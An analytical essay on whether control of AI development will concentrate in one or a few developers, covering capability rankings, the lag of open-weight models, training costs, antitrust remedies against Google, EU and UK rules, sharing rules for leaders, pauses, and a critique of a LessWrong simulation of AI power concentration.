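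Three AI projects can restrain one another only if none is so far ahead that it can ignore the other two. Public rankings leave out unreleased models, so independent evaluators would need access to those models to measure any project's lead, whether one project held them or several.

The cost of training a dangerous model could matter most. As long as training takes thousands of specialised chips, governments can restrict it by controlling compute. If an ordinary computer were enough, preventing a catastrophe would require governments to monitor almost everyone, which would create the means for a permanent dictatorship. Restrictions are therefore easiest to justify while training is expensive, provided that governments use the time to build defences that will still work when it is cheap.

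## Whether centralisation is inevitable

If one organisation will end up controlling AI development whatever anyone does, there is little point in debating whether a merger would be safer. People who call centralisation inevitable may mean that a few developers will lead, that a single developer will eventually lead, or that no policy could change the outcome. A few developers already lead, but this doesn't show that one of them will defeat the rest. A single leader also wouldn't necessarily be permanent. Standard Oil once controlled most American oil refining, and the US Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911.

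### Three arguments for inevitability

Davidson and Hadshar, who tentatively oppose merging Western AGI projects, reply to three arguments that centralisation will happen anyway.

One argument that centralisation is inevitable relies on economies of scale. If training keeps getting more expensive, eventually only one project may be able to pay for it. Davidson and Hadshar accept that rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, two projects can share the revenue equally and both cover their costs.

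This test slightly overstates the room for a second firm, because competition also lowers prices. In the entry model used earlier, one firm earns 36 before paying its fixed cost, while two firms earn only 32 between them. If the fixed cost is 17, a single firm earns more than double its cost, but two firms would earn 16 each and lose money. The market has room for two firms only if a single firm's revenue is comfortably above double the fixed cost.

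A single project might still be more efficient, since it would avoid paying for the same work twice. Davidson and Hadshar reply that free markets don't always produce the most efficient arrangement, and that competing projects may innovate enough to justify the duplication. Competition law also discourages monopolies.

Another argument is that the first project to automate AI research could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which Davidson usually defines as controlling more than 99% of economic output and being able to keep that control indefinitely. He and Hadshar are very concerned about this, but they think outside oversight and rules forcing the leader to share older models could make it very unlikely.

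Finally, the US government might centralise AI development for national security. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to get heavily involved, but point out that it could do so through defence contracts or partnerships with several companies. The US buys fighter jets this way, from both Lockheed Martin and Boeing. However, defence contracting can reduce competition. In 2022, the Pentagon reported that the number of its main aerospace and defence contractors had fallen from 51 to five since the 1990s, after mergers that it had encouraged.

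| Argument | Will a few developers lead? | Will one developer lead? | Is policy powerless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economies of scale | Probably | Only if revenue is small compared with training costs | No |
| Decisive lead | Yes | Yes, if the lead compounds and rivals can't copy it | Only once the leader has won |
| Government takeover | Probably | Only if the government merges the projects or closes all but one | No, because a takeover is itself a policy |

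Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, argues in Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* that technology alone does not settle whether power becomes centralised, because legislators and institutions can still choose how much efficiency to give up for safety and individual freedom. Computers in the 1960s were huge machines from companies such as IBM, until hobbyists helped to make them small and cheap. Barak admits that AI is moving in the opposite direction, because more computing power makes models more capable, and he worries that concentrated power could be the default. Legislators and institutions could prevent this, but they might not do so.

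### How often the lead changes

Since 2024, AI models have stayed at the top of the rankings for much less time than before, which suggests that no developer is pulling away from the others. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024 and was the first of 17 new leaders up to June 2026. These models led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for more than 98 days.

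The count exaggerates how often the leading *company* changes. OpenAI led for more than six months from September 2024, first with o1-mini for 96 days and then with o1 for 98. Epoch AI also counts a new leader even if its advantage is within the margin of error. In the June data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was first with 161.3 points, effectively tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 161.0. But frequent ties are also evidence that nobody is far ahead, at least among models the public can use.

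The lead has since moved again, at least on another index. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public model on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

The companies competing for first place have changed much less. The AI Now Institute observed that the main competitors were almost the same after two years: Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stability AI and Inflection AI, which had once looked like serious challengers, were no longer on the list. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The rankings therefore contradict the claim that one developer is already winning, but they are consistent with a few developers continuing to lead.

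### How far behind open-weight models are

A leading AI developer no longer has exclusive access to a capability once an open-weight model matches it. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the frontier on average between January and late May 2026.

For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date when the leading model was not significantly better. Because test scores are imprecise, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the results. It used a lenient test, treating an open-weight model as level with an older leader if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the lag rose to six months.

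Even six months may be an underestimate. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public tests. Developers also don't always release their best models.

The gap isn't clearly closing. Epoch AI had earlier estimated it at three months. In June 2026, Jamie Dborin, founder of the AI company Doubleword, fitted a straight line to the lag on one popular index, and the line reached zero on 3 December. He warned against trusting this projection because the average lag across 18 measures had stayed at just under five months (Dborin 2026, *Prediction*).

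Raschka found that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. A model's lag is shortest on the day it comes out. Kimi was only 64 days behind at its release on 4 November, and its lag then grew by a day each day. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024 and China's DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, so the lag at release has risen and fallen without a clear trend.

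Chinese developers may fall further behind American ones. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimated that their lag could grow to nine months. The US government had made it harder for them to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries, and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had reportedly postponed releases. American developers had also strengthened their defences against distillation. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT chip can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations per second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin.

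The nine-month gap was a projection, and Raschka later measured a much smaller one. But the size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of test. On another index from Artificial Analysis, which had just added tests that Chinese models did poorly on, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47.

Followers also depend on companies continuing to publish their models. Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the best-known open-weight ones, sells access to its larger Qwen 4 but hasn't published the model's parameters. If other leading Chinese developers did the same, open-weight models could quickly fall further behind even if China's best models kept pace.

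### Why old capabilities get cheaper as the frontier gets more expensive

The price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell by more than 99% between November 2022 and October 2024, from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens, according to Stanford's AI Index. Competition has continued to lower prices. In October 2026, DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, released updates that could finish tasks for less, and MiniMax claimed a 70% cost reduction (PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*).

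Training a model of a given ability also takes less computing power than it used to. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scored 149.7, almost the same as GPT-5's 150.0 in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about a seventh as much compute, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. DeepSeek could also learn from others' earlier work.

Meanwhile, the largest training runs have become much more expensive. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that their cost had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. To see how both trends can continue together, suppose that a frontier model costs $1 billion to train and that this growth continues. Suppose also that the cost of reproducing the original model falls to a quarter of its previous level each year:

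| Year | Training a frontier model | Reproducing the year 0 model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $2.4 billion | $250 million |
| 2 | $5.8 billion | $63 million |
| 3 | $13.8 billion | $16 million |

A company with $100 million can't afford to train a frontier model in any of these years, but by year 2 it can train one as good as the leader's model from year 0. Over time, more organisations gain any given capability while fewer can afford the newest one, so the claims that AI is spreading and that it is concentrating may both be true.

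Access to older capabilities helps more with some tasks than with others. A model that translates contracts well will still do so after a better one appears. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming tasks that had lifted Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Open-weight models can even lead in a particular field. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

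In hacking or war, by contrast, success depends on being better than the opponent. A defender with last year's model may lose to an attacker with this year's, however cheap the older one has become. Cheap older models therefore protect customers from high prices better than they protect anyone from a rival with a decisive lead.

Freely available parameters also don't remove the need for expensive hardware. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Even at four bits per parameter, the model would need about 550 gigabytes of memory, nearly twice what one Rubin chip has. Most people who want to use such a model will have to rent a cloud company's machines.

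### Training at several sites

Developers can connect several sites for one training run, so the electricity available at a single site need not limit the largest runs or the leader's advantage. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023, and in 2025 Microsoft connected data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta to work on the same training job. Spreading the machines across sites does not spread control of them, and it may favour the biggest companies, because few others own several large sites.

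Control over AI development would be more dispersed if many independent owners could pool their chips to train models. The main obstacle is that chips normally exchange results after every training step, and ordinary internet connections are too slow for this. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains alone for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. In their tests, it worked as well as ordinary training with about 500 times less communication.

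The company Prime Intellect used this approach in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1 on machines across three continents. The model had 10 billion parameters and learned from a trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, which gives

6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²²

calculations in total. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶, or about 8,000 times as many. A better method of communication doesn't close a gap that large. The participants would also have to bring together as many chips as a frontier developer owns.

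### The Google search case

The antitrust case against Google over its search engine shows how slowly courts can act. The US Department of Justice sued in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, and in September 2025 he decided on remedies. Google may not make exclusive deals for its search engine or its Gemini app, and it must share some of its search data with qualified competitors and supply them with search results. But it can keep Chrome and continue paying companies such as Apple to make its search engine the default.

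Because the remedies cover Gemini, Google can't use exclusive deals to extend its search monopoly into AI. Search data could also help AI companies, because chatbots need current information. In November 2026, a technical committee that oversees the remedies told the judge that Google could supply results to generative AI companies while blocking "grounding", which means giving a model search results to base its answers on (Koenig (2026), *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). Under this restriction, a chatbot might be able to show Google's links but not use them to write an answer, which would make the results much less useful.

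The remedies were still not ready in late October, nearly a year after the final order, and the judge expressed concern about the delay (Koenig (2026), *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). Google complained that the enforcers wanted measures beyond the order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

Both sides in the Google search case have appealed and asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Koenig (2026), *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). Google says it earned its dominance (Koenig (2026), *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*). The enforcers object to the continued payments to Apple and others (MediaPost (2026), *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*). The states argue that unless the court bans Google from paying to be the default, the company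 can use the profits of its illegal conduct to buy its future position (Dreid (2026), *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

A court remedy that takes more than six years can still help competitors in a market that one company has dominated for two decades, but it would come too late to stop an AI developer whose lead compounds over months. Court cases are therefore a better response to economies of scale, which reduce the number of developers gradually, than to a decisive lead.

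### European and British competition rules

The European Union has tried to act faster by writing rules in advance. Its Digital Markets Act imposes duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms many businesses rely on to reach customers. In January 2026, the European Commission began to specify how Google must let competing AI services use the same Android features as Gemini. It also began to specify how Google must share search data and whether chatbot providers qualify for it.

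British law gives the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) similar powers over companies with "strategic market status". In October 2025, the CMA gave Google this status for search, which lets the CMA set rules for Google's conduct without proving that Google has broken the law. The decision covered the AI summaries in Google's search results but left out the Gemini assistant for now.

Partnerships are harder for competition authorities to deal with than mergers. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority spent more than a year considering Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. In March 2025, it concluded that it couldn't investigate the partnership as a merger, because Microsoft had strong influence over OpenAI but had not gained control. A cloud company can therefore get much of the benefit of buying a developer without a merger review.

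These rules could stop large companies from using phones, search engines and cloud services to favour their own AI. They don't make frontier training cheaper, so they are more likely to preserve competition among a few developers than to create many new ones.

### Public compute and portable data

Governments can also provide computing power themselves. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and uses about five megawatts of electricity. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, uses nearly 200 times as much. The European Union plans to raise €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. That would be a large increase in computing power, but €20 billion is only a few per cent of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expected to spend in 2026 alone.

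Public compute on this scale won't end the companies' dominance of frontier training, but it can let university researchers study open-weight models, train specialised ones and develop safety tests. If a government later needs to inspect a frontier developer, it will have more experts from outside those companies to choose from.

Alex Komoroske, a software entrepreneur, wants to disperse control over personal data rather than over training. In Cosmos Institute's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future*, he accepts that models may have to be centralised because of their cost. But he sees no reason why the company that provides a model should also store each user's memories and personal information. People could control this information themselves and use it with any company's model.

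This would weaken the lock-in that von Thun expects from personal agents. In the earlier example, switching to a better agent took two years to pay off, but it would take only two months if portable data cut the cost of switching from $120 to $10. Developers would then have to keep improving their agents to retain users, although the number of developers who could afford to train the best models might stay the same.

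Switching cloud providers will also become cheaper in January 2027, when the EU's Data Act bans cloud companies from charging customers to leave, though incompatible chips will remain an obstacle.

### Limiting the leader's advantage

Davidson and Hadshar propose that governments make the leading project sell the public cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, so that it couldn't hoard its abilities or charge monopoly prices for them. It would also have to sell competing projects the parameters of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Effective compute counts both the computing power used in training and improvements in algorithms. A new algorithm that achieves the same result with a third of the chips triples effective compute.

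Suppose that the computing power used for the largest models grows fivefold a year and that algorithms become three times as efficient, which is roughly what researchers estimated for the early 2020s. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. The time it takes to grow tenfold is

ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85 years

or about ten months. If AI made progress three times as fast, the same rule would give competitors models that were only about three and a half months old. A rule that let the leader keep its models for a fixed ten months, by contrast, would allow a much larger gap in capability once progress accelerated.

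This rule would be difficult to enforce. A regulator would have to know about the leader's best model, even if it was unreleased, and estimate how much the leader's secret algorithms had improved. Even with enforcement, competitors would get a good model but not necessarily the methods or chips to build a better one. Thieves could also steal the parameters from any buyer, so the rule would make it harder to keep dangerous capabilities among a few organisations. A government might have to exempt models that could help people make biological weapons, but these are the models that give their owner the most power over others.

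Davidson and Hadshar admit that the leading project would remain hugely powerful even if these measures worked. The rules would also have to come into force before the leader was strong enough to block or ignore them.

### A pause for all the leaders or half of them

A government worried about safety might order developers to pause. Pope, the AI researcher who thinks AI will be easy to control, observed that the effect on centralisation depends on which developers have to stop. Pausing all the leading developers would very likely reduce centralisation because others could catch up, but pausing only half of them would probably increase it because the other half could pull further ahead.

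Suppose that two leading developers score 100 on some measure of capability, two followers score 80, and each developer gains five points a month. If both leaders pause for four months, all four developers end up at 100. If only one leader pauses, the other reaches 120 and becomes the sole leader, while the remaining three are at 100.

A pause could narrow the gap by less than this calculation suggests. The paused developer could keep buying chips and improving its algorithms, then leap ahead when the pause ended. The followers might also slow down, because they would have no new models to distil.

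If the United States alone paused frontier training, Chinese developers could catch up or take the lead. American restrictions on chips instead slow the followers, which could increase the leaders' advantage, whatever the benefits for security. Pope tentatively suggested that slowing progress in chips for everybody would reduce centralisation, because large organisations gain the most from better hardware.

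### A simulation of public reaction

Even effective policies could come too late. *AI Power Concentration*, an interactive simulation that its author presented on the forum LessWrong, models the growth of AI companies and society's attempts to restrain them. The leading developers start with 8% of "effective economic power" in 2025. If they pass 60%, the outcome counts as a stable autocracy that nobody inside the system can end. With the default settings, this happens in 2030 or 2031.

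The simulation links three processes through differential equations, which describe how quickly each one changes. People take 1.5 years to recognise job losses as a problem for society as a whole. Legislators need another 2.5 years to pass laws. As the developers grow richer, their lobbying weakens those laws. The result is

net reaction = policy strength × (1 − elite capture)

where elite capture is the share of a policy's effect that lobbying cancels out. By default, laws can be at most 50% effective, and lobbying can cancel up to 60% of their effect. With lobbying at its maximum, the net reaction can't exceed 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, however angry the public becomes.

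The author offers historical ranges for both inputs. The effectiveness of laws runs from about 0.4 for the EU's AI Act to 0.7 for strong American competition enforcement, while lobbying has cancelled 40% to 80% of policies in telecommunications and finance. These ranges give very different results:

| Effectiveness of laws | Maximum elite capture | Highest net reaction at that capture |
|---|---|---|
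| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 (default) | 0.6 (default) | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.42 |

The reaction could therefore be five times as strong in one case as in another without leaving the author's own ranges.

The author emphasises lobbying and claims that it can make the net reaction negative. This is impossible in the equation under the default settings, because at least 40% of a policy's effect always survives lobbying. The author also reports that, in every scenario, the net reaction is below 0.08 when the crisis arrives. Policy strength must then be below 0.08/0.4 = 0.2, compared with a maximum of 0.5, so the delays must weaken the reaction at least as much as lobbying does.

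Those delays add up to four years. If serious job losses began in 2026, new laws would start to work in 2030, about when the developers reach 60%. Governments can sometimes act without new laws, as the US government did when it used existing powers to force Claude Fable 5 off the market three days after its release. But that order concerned security, and taxing AI companies or supporting people who had lost their jobs would usually require legislation.

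The simulation also lets users test policies, but the size of each policy's effect is built in. It assumes that open-source AI reduces the leading developers' advantage by 40%, competition rules slow automated research by 30%, and a wealth tax slows the growth of capital by 20%. Users can see what would follow from these figures, but they can't use the simulation to check whether the figures are realistic.

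The author tested how much each assumption matters by raising and lowering it by 50%. The strength of the research feedback loop and the speed at which AI improves had the largest effects. Adding competitors beyond about three had surprisingly little effect, which the author attributes to market shares consolidating regardless. This can't be evidence that competition fails, because consolidation is built into the model. The 60% belongs to a group of leading developers, so the simulation also doesn't show that one company will defeat the others.

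Slower job losses delay the crisis to 2033–2036 in one scenario and 2039–2042 in another. In the fastest scenario, which uses the default settings, AI automates 60% to 70% of mid-level office work in 2026 and 2027, and unemployment among professionals rises sharply. In an August 2026 study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement in the United States. The period covered by the fastest scenario doesn't end for another year, but the slower scenarios currently look more plausible, and they leave more time to pass laws while employers still need workers.
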